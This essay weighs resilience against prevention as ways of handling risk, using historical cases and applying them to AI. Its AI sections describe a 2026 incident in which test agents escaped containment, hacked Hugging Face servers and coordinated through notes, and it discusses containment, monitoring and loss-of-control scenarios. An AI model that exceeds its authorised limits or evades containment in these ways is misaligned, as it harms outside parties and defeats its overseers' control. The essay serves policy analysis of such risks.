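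The escape on 20 September led to a broader pause. The Press Trust of India reported that OpenAI would stop all other training, testing and use of its most capable models that involved tools. Days later, the Wall Street Journal reported that the company had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits. Anthropic had withheld Mythos Preview because people might misuse it, but OpenAI was concerned about what Astra might do unprompted.

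OpenAI has continued to expand access to other models. By mid-November it had opened GPT-6 Cyber, a security model, to customers of its programme for defenders, according to The Vanguard's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026).

### Alignment, governance or security

People who have studied the breach disagree about what kind of failure it was. Ajeya Cotra, one of the three independent investigators, wrote on the blog Planned Obsolescence that she personally considered it a major warning shot, and possibly the last. The argument for calling it an alignment failure is that nobody told the agents to attack Hugging Face, many of them recognised that they should not, and training had rewarded similar behaviour. According to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026), researchers say better security alone will not prevent similar incidents as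 agents become more capable.

The breach is limited evidence about the agents' goals, because OpenAI had asked them to hack, removed safeguards and set some of them impossible tasks. They showed no sign of wanting power for its own sake, and they worked together badly at times. But companies will give agents impossible tasks by accident too, as OpenAI did in May when it told an agent to use online files it had no permission to access. That agent also tried to get onto the internet.

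California's lawsuit treats the breach as a failure of governance. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, called it "the predictable result of an internal culture" that puts growth and speed ahead of safety (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*, 2026). *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026), from the security research firm IANS, also criticises the company for missing warning signs. OpenAI's own timeline is the best evidence for this view, because it shows that staff saw the agents' behaviour in May and June and the tests continued. OpenAI replied that the lawsuit singles it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has found, according to The Vanguard. That may well be true, but it doesn't explain the decision on 27 June.

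The breach involved mistakes familiar to security specialists. Many of OpenAI's test environments shared a single login, a supporting service gave the agents a route out, and people had left Hugging Face passwords on the public internet. The agents also used flaws that nobody had known about, so prompt patching would not have been enough. Infosecurity Magazine's *You Are Not the Target of AI Agents* argues that companies should rethink whom they expect to attack them, because the agents treated Hugging Face as a shortcut to something else. A company can normally ask who would gain from robbing it, but that question would not have led Hugging Face to expect an attack from software taking a test at another company.

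These explanations are compatible, but they imply different fixes. Better isolation or a decision to stop the test in June would probably have prevented this attack. Neither would have changed what the model was trying to do, so OpenAI would have had to make sure every later barrier held against the same behaviour. Alignment would matter more with a more capable model, because such a model could find more ways around each barrier.

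OpenAI's leaders had made the case for resilience. According to the Los Angeles Times, Sam Altman and the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, once compared AI safeguards to better roads, seat belts and traffic laws. In this comparison, Hugging Face was like a pedestrian, because it was not using the model that attacked it and had no say in how OpenAI tested that model.

Much of the evidence about training still comes from OpenAI alone. Its agreement with Wijk and colleagues excluded from their investigation how the behaviour arose, whether the safeguards worked and whether the planned remedies would work. It also let OpenAI remove non-public information from their report, although they said nothing important to their conclusions was missing. Before the report came out, METR called for independent investigations that would also trace such behaviour to its causes in training, according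 to The Decoder. California alleges in its complaint that OpenAI answered the state's subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted messages. If the lawsuit proceeds, the state can ask the court to order OpenAI to hand over more.

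## What decided the outcome in each case

The agents that broke into Hugging Face did little lasting damage, so OpenAI could learn from a mistake it was slow to notice. Software companies and carmakers also learned from failures that left them able to try again. Biologists doubt that anyone would get a second try with a mirror bacterium. The table compares the seven cases, with cars and social media on separate rows because they turned out so differently. The column "Defence against hazard" compares how fast people improved their defences with how fast the danger grew.

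| Case | Largest single loss | Delay before harm is seen | Attribution | Recovery | Defence against hazard | Shared failure | Control at the source | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software worms | Billions of dollars, on rough estimates | Minutes to days | Easy for the flaw, hard for the author | Days to weeks | Too slow in an outbreak, faster between outbreaks | High: most computers ran the same software | Flaws yes, attackers no | Resilience worked, after painful years |
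| Cars | One crash | None | Easy, but people mostly blamed drivers until the 1960s | None for the dead, full for society | Slow but steady | Low | Yes, through carmakers | US deaths per mile down by four fifths |
| Social media | Small harms to very many people | Years | Disputed | Unknown | Rules lag behind products | Moderate: rivals copy designs | Possible, through a few companies | Unsettled |
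| Banks, 2008 | Trillions of dollars of output | Years of build-up, then weeks | Clear afterwards | Years, with government rescues | Too slow | Severe | Partly, through lending rules | Cleaning up alone failed |
| Ozone layer | Two thirds of the world's ozone by 2065 (simulated) | A decade or more | Strong, from laboratory work and measurements | Decades | Too slow, had people waited | Severe: everyone depends on one layer | Yes, through few producers | Prevention worked |
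| Mirror bacteria | Possibly many species, including humans | Unknown | Mechanism predicted | Probably impossible | Probably too slow | Severe | Yes, so far | Nobody has made one |
| AI-found flaws, 2026 | No catastrophe by November | Defenders saw most flaws before any harm | Easy for the flaw, hard for the attacker | Usually possible | Finding far outran repair | High: many products share code | For months only | Partial success, still open |
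| Hugging Face, 2026 | 41 servers and four private code repositories | Two days at most for the victim, nine for OpenAI | Nine days, with the victim's help | Days | OpenAI's first repair lasted three days | High: about 700 similar agents | Yes, but OpenAI acted late | Contained, partly by luck |

Some of these entries are judgments rather than measurements, and the results of the two 2026 cases could still change.

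### When resilience worked

Resilience did most of the work against worms and much of it on the roads. Comparing those two cases with the others suggests five conditions:

- No single failure stopped people from correcting its cause.
- People saw the harm before they had committed themselves to much more of it.
- Somebody could trace the harm to a cause and had the power to change it.
- Defences improved faster than the hazard grew.
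- Some of the protection did not have the weakness that the hazard exploited.

Resilience did badly, or would have, where one of its conditions was missing. Social media regulators still cannot trace most of the harm. The banks' private protections all depended on house prices. If governments had waited for skin cancers to appear before restricting CFCs, they would have acted decades too late. Mirror bacteria might leave nobody able to correct the mistake of creating them.

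This list omits control at the source because that determines whether people have an alternative when the conditions for resilience fail. Governments could regulate the few companies that made CFCs, but nobody could stop people from writing computer worms. Fortunately, people could recover from worms. The most dangerous hazards are those that people can neither recover from nor control at the source.

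Worms are an exception to the list in one respect. Most computers had the same flaws, so Slammer reached nearly all its targets in ten minutes. Resilience still worked because a patch was as easy to copy as a worm. The banks in 2008 also shared a weakness, but no one could fix it by copying a patch to all of them. They needed money from institutions that were not in trouble.

Cars are an awkward case too, because only society as a whole can recover from a fatal crash and learn from it. Ozone is hard to classify because governments needed adaptation to make prevention work.

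The table's eight cases are also too few to show which condition matters most, particularly since several conditions tend to fail together. The historical cases all come from societies that survived to keep records, so the table would omit a hazard that destroyed everyone it struck. This makes resilience look somewhat better than it is.

### Wildavsky's two rules

The best-known defence of resilience is *Searching for Safety* (1988), by the American political scientist Aaron Wildavsky. Its chapter *Anticipation versus Resilience* contrasts anticipation, which means predicting dangers and preventing them before they do damage, with resilience, which means coping with unexpected dangers once they have appeared. Wildavsky preferred resilience because life is so uncertain that people who try to anticipate dangers will often guess wrong.

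In the later article *Risk and Safety*, Aaron and Adam Wildavsky argue that to anticipate a danger, people have to know what kind of harm to expect, how likely it is, and what would prevent it without making things worse. They argue that resilience requires much less prediction, but does require general resources such as wealth, knowledge and organisations that can respond to an unforeseen problem.

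This rule about knowledge works well for worms, since nobody could have predicted which flaw an attacker would use next. It also fits cars after 1966, when engineers knew how people died in crashes and had remedies available. It fits mirror bacteria much less well, because nobody can estimate the probability of a disaster. Someone who insisted on knowing all three things before acting would let scientists create the bacteria and then deal with the results.

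For banks, whether regulators could have anticipated the hazard depends on whether the hazard was the crash or the reckless mortgages that were one of its main causes. Greenspan argued for cleaning up after bubbles because he thought nobody could identify one in advance, an argument close to Wildavsky's. Regulators could not anticipate the crash, but they did know what a reckless mortgage looked like and how to forbid it.

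Wildavsky's second rule concerned how bad the harm could be. In *The Prophylactic Presidency*, Wildavsky and Weiner (1978) wrote that a society so fragile that the slightest error could spread and cause a catastrophe would need to anticipate the difficulties from which it could not recover. The next year, after the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, Wildavsky (1979) recommended guarding against only "the most likely or most dangerous" evils and dealing with the others as they occurred, in *Trial Without Error*, a letter to *American Scientist*. This rule favors prevention for mirror bacteria and CFCs.

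The same letter contains two warnings that fit the later cases. He wrote that leaving everything to resilience would overload people's capacity to respond, which is roughly what happened to the volunteers who received thousands of AI-generated flaw reports in 2026. He also feared concentration, the risk bankers took when they all held the same securities. He had no objection to nuclear power as one source of energy among several, but he would have wanted to limit it if it looked likely to dominate the industry.

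He also thought calm could be dangerous. According to Hidden Cove's *Carrying the Fire*, an essay on his book, he drew on the ecologist C. S. Holling, who found that populations in stable, mild environments were much less able to survive extremes than those used to constant disturbance. Haldane made a similar point about banks before 2008.

Wildavsky would still have disliked many of today's arguments for prevention. He thought that demanding proof of safety before every trial would stop people from learning anything, and would have prevented the steam engine. Preventing one danger also uses money that people might need for another. His objection is weak against a ban on mirror bacteria, because the ban costs little, and much stronger against halting AI development.

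Katzman (1988), in a review of *Searching for Safety*, wrote that anticipation is fruitful when a technology is familiar and its consequences are not catastrophic, while general resilience may be more cost-effective when the technology is unfamiliar. He did not say what to do about a technology that is both unfamiliar and potentially catastrophic, which is how many researchers see advanced AI.

In *Risk and resilience for unknown, unquantifiable, systemic, and unlikely/catastrophic threats*, Baum (2015) argued that people almost always know something about a threat, so they can use either a risk or a resilience approach. He found the two about equally suitable in general, but gave AI as one example of a threat for which lowering the probability might be more effective than increasing resilience.

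### Perrow on accidents that nobody can stop

The sociologist Charles Perrow focused more on how a system is organised than on how much people know about a danger. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), which grew out of his work on Three Mile Island, he asked whether a system's parts interact in ways its operators cannot foresee, and whether the system is tightly coupled, meaning that one step follows another too quickly, and with too little slack, for anyone to intervene. As Lodge (2009) summarises in *The Public Management of Risk*, complexity and tight coupling together let small glitches grow into disasters. Perrow thought such accidents were bound to happen eventually, and that adding safety devices could make them more likely by adding new interactions. He recommended giving up technologies whose possible harm was great enough, such as nuclear power.

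The banks of 2008 fit his description closely. Their securities were too complicated for investors to understand, and they relied on loans that lasted only days, so a fall in house prices in one country became a worldwide panic. Roads are the opposite case, because one crash rarely causes another. The Slammer worm spread too quickly for anyone to intervene, but it was simple, and engineers soon understood it well enough to prevent a repeat.

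Perrow's theory is less useful for explaining ozone depletion. CFCs built up slowly, the chemistry was fairly simple, and everyone had years to step in. The danger came from the long delay between cause and effect, which a theory of sudden accidents does not cover. Gradual AI risk could involve a similar delay.

The Hugging Face breach fits only half of his description. The agents were supposed to work separately but interacted in ways that OpenAI had not planned. But the staff had plenty of time, because the June alert came two weeks before the break-in. A better explanation may be what Lodge, citing the sociologist Diane Vaughan, calls the "normalization" of deviance, in which people get used to a warning sign because nothing bad has followed it yet. In May, OpenAI's staff had already seen agents reach the internet without permission.

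Perrow also noticed that unexpected interactions and tight coupling call for opposite kinds of management. Unexpected interactions require people on the spot who are free to improvise, while tight coupling requires central control and drilled responses. A company that runs thousands of fast agents may need both, and Perrow doubted that any organisation could combine them.

Backups can also fail for the same reason as the thing they protect. Lodge describes a blackout in London in 2003, when hospitals had emergency generators but had not stored diesel to run them. During the English floods of July 2007, some flood barriers never arrived because the access roads were under water. A list of defences would have included both the generators and the barriers, without showing that they depended on stored diesel and passable roads.

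### Learning about harm by waiting or by using

In a 2023 paper, Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman modelled how fast a society should adopt a technology that raises productivity in many industries but may turn out to be disastrous. Nobody knows at first whether it will, and industries that have adopted it may be unable to go back. They found that society should adopt it slowly at first and then faster, because each year without a disaster makes it more likely that the technology is safe. If the damage would grow with the technology's productivity, society should adopt a faster-improving technology more slowly. Companies that do not pay for all the harm they cause will adopt it too soon.

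Quiet years are more reassuring when a dangerous technology would be likely to show signs of danger. Suppose a technology has a 20% chance of being dangerous and, if it is, a 10% chance of showing signs of it each year. After ten quiet years, the chance that it is dangerous falls to about 8%. If the yearly chance of a sign were only 1%, the chance that it is dangerous would fall only to about 18%. An AI system that concealed its aims would be like the second technology, so people would learn very little by waiting.

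In a 2024 paper, Joshua Gans questioned the assumption that people learn about a technology's harms simply by waiting. He argued that if people discover harms mainly by using the technology, slow adoption also delays the discovery. This generally favours faster adoption, especially if people can reverse it later.

Cars fit Gans's model, since engineers learned from crashes and could change the next year's cars. CFCs fit Acemoglu and Lensman's better. Chemists learned about them from laboratory work and measurements of the atmosphere, so selling more spray cans would have done more damage without teaching them much. Biologists studying mirror bacteria can work with single molecules and don't need to make the organism. Anthropic's limited release of Mythos Preview fell between the two economic models, because defenders learned by using an AI system that the company could still withhold.

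Both models support caution about open releases of the most capable AI, because nobody can reverse them. Neither is much help in assessing the risk of extinction or a permanent loss of control, since both assume society can still act after it learns the bad news.

### Fifty shocks

A gradual danger may test the same defences many times. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a society faces 50 shocks, each with a 1% chance of causing an unrecoverable loss. The chance of getting through all 50 is 0.99^50, or about 60.5%, so the chance of an unrecoverable loss is about 39.5%.

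If people learn from each shock, the chance of an unrecoverable loss might fall by a tenth each time, from 1% to 0.9% and then 0.81%. If the hazard instead outgrows the defences, the chance might rise by 5% each time, from 1% to 1.05% after the first shock and to nearly 11% by the fiftieth.

| How the chance changes after each shock | Total chance after 10 shocks | Total chance after 50 shocks |
|---|---|---|
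| Falls by a tenth | 6.3% | 9.5% |
| Stays at 1% | 9.6% | 39.5% |
| Rises by 5% | 11.9% | 88% |

Whether the chance is rising or falling matters more than where it starts. If prevention halved the starting chance to 0.5% but the hazard still outgrew the defences, the total would be about 65%. Holding the chance at 1% would give a total of 39.5%.

The three societies look almost the same after ten shocks. Each has had about a nine in ten chance of avoiding an unrecoverable loss. Someone who began by thinking the three paths equally likely, and then saw ten shocks pass safely, would give the falling path a 34% probability and the rising path 32%. People can learn almost nothing from a good record about which path they are on, so they need some other way to find out.

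The example assumes that shocks are separate and that people notice them. Kasirzadeh's "perfect storm" resembles the rising path because each harm weakens the response to the next. Growing dependence on AI might not produce anything people would recognise as a shock.

### AI misuse

A criminal with a powerful AI model resembles the attackers that software companies already know, and the 2026 effort to patch software before attackers could exploit it met most of the conditions for resilience. The condition in doubt was the speed of defence, because repairs fell far behind, and better models could widen the gap.

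Biological misuse may be different, since an engineered epidemic could be far harder to recover from than a computer worm. Narayanan and Kapoor favour screening dangerous materials, which should work against terrorists who use AI as long as they still need those materials. But this defence depends on controlling a source, in this case the materials rather than the model.

### Misaligned AI

The breach of Hugging Face was recoverable, and the company noticed it within two days. Its own staff and systems gave it some protection that did not depend on OpenAI telling it what was happening. In these respects the incident resembled an ordinary break-in, which partly supports Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that the same defences work against criminals and misaligned AI.

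The other conditions held only in part. OpenAI could have traced the danger and stopped it early but did neither, and its first fix lasted only three days. One fault in training also showed up in hundreds of agents at once.

Each condition is less likely to hold as AI systems grow more capable. If companies give agents control of larger systems, a single failure can do more damage. Failures would be harder to notice and trace if agents learned to hide their reasoning, and each new generation of agents may find ways around defences built for the last one. Defenders who use AI to keep up may be relying on systems with the same fault, much as the hospitals with generators relied on diesel they did not have.

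Gradual dependence makes harm harder to see in time. Gruetzemacher explicitly leaves detection out of his plan for responding to a loss of control, and he acknowledges that some incidents may move faster than people can make decisions. When control is lost slowly, people may instead not know when to begin the response.

Narayanan and Kapoor would answer that organisations can keep losses recoverable with the controls they recommend, such as narrow permissions and human approval. This answer is strongest for a company that suffers the harm from its own mistakes. In their 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they argue that accidents mostly hurt the country that regulates badly, which gives each government a reason to be careful. The Hugging Face breach weakens that argument. One company's carelessness harmed another, and California alleges that OpenAI's agents also got into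 foreign government databases. If the harm crosses borders, governments and companies have less reason to limit their own agents.

Kokotajlo and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project expect such controls to fail against more capable systems. They would answer that the 2026 incidents show only how well the controls work against clumsy agents that write their plans in plain English. The calculation above supports part of their case. It shows that a long run of recoverable incidents would look much the same whether the danger was shrinking or growing, but not that the danger is growing.

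Neither side can directly measure the chance of an unrecoverable loss, but both could track the factors that should affect it, such as how many agents get past their limits, how long it takes someone to notice, and how long it then takes to stop them. If people keep getting faster at noticing and stopping these agents while the agents grow more capable, Narayanan and Kapoor's position becomes more plausible. If people get slower, or if outsiders keep finding incidents that the developer missed, the case for prevention becomes stronger. None of these measurements would detect a system that hid successfully.

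### Measures that serve both strategies

Better incident records would help whichever camp is right. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures, relies on news reports, so it misses failures that journalists never hear about. If reporting were compulsory and included near misses, defenders would learn what to fix, and governments could see whether developers were keeping control. To use the reports, governments would need enough technical staff to read them, which both camps want governments to have, and some power to act on them.

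The two camps jointly proposed in Asterisk that outside auditors examine systems during training as well as afterwards. An auditor at OpenAI in May 2026 might have asked why agents were leaving notes for one another. The answer could have led the company to change the training (prevention) or tighten the isolation (resilience). Both camps also thought rapid AI progress in secret would be dangerous, and audits would make such progress harder to hide.

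Limits on what agents can reach keep losses recoverable and give researchers more time to work on alignment. Some limits could be physical, such as the hardware Gruetzemacher suggests, which would stop an autonomous system from acting without cryptographic authorisation. He thinks such limits might also discourage a hostile AI system from trying to take over, because it could not be confident of succeeding. This deterrent would work only on a system that weighs its chances, so it is a weaker reason to build the limits than the protection they give against any intruder.

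Organisations should also avoid relying on one model for everything, including monitoring. Manual methods need regular practice too, or they will become like the hospitals' generators.

Liability could also serve both strategies. Katzman criticised Wildavsky for disliking the American system of lawsuits, arguing that compensation spreads the cost of accidents and can make people readier to accept a new technology. If OpenAI had to pay for the harm its agents caused, the victims would recover sooner and the company would have more reason to stop a suspicious test. Liability would not help with a loss so large that nobody was left to sue or pay.

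Other measures, such as open releases of the most capable models, help one strategy at the expense of the other. A long halt to AI development would keep control at the source, but Wildavsky would object that it would deprive society of wealth and knowledge it might need in some other emergency.

When a risk grows gradually, people may not notice that resilience has stopped working. Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to change course in time. To do that, governments have to decide in advance which observations would make them change, such as a serious escape that went unnoticed for months or a critical service that could no longer run without AI. Deciding when to switch off a system would be much harder once hospitals depended on it.
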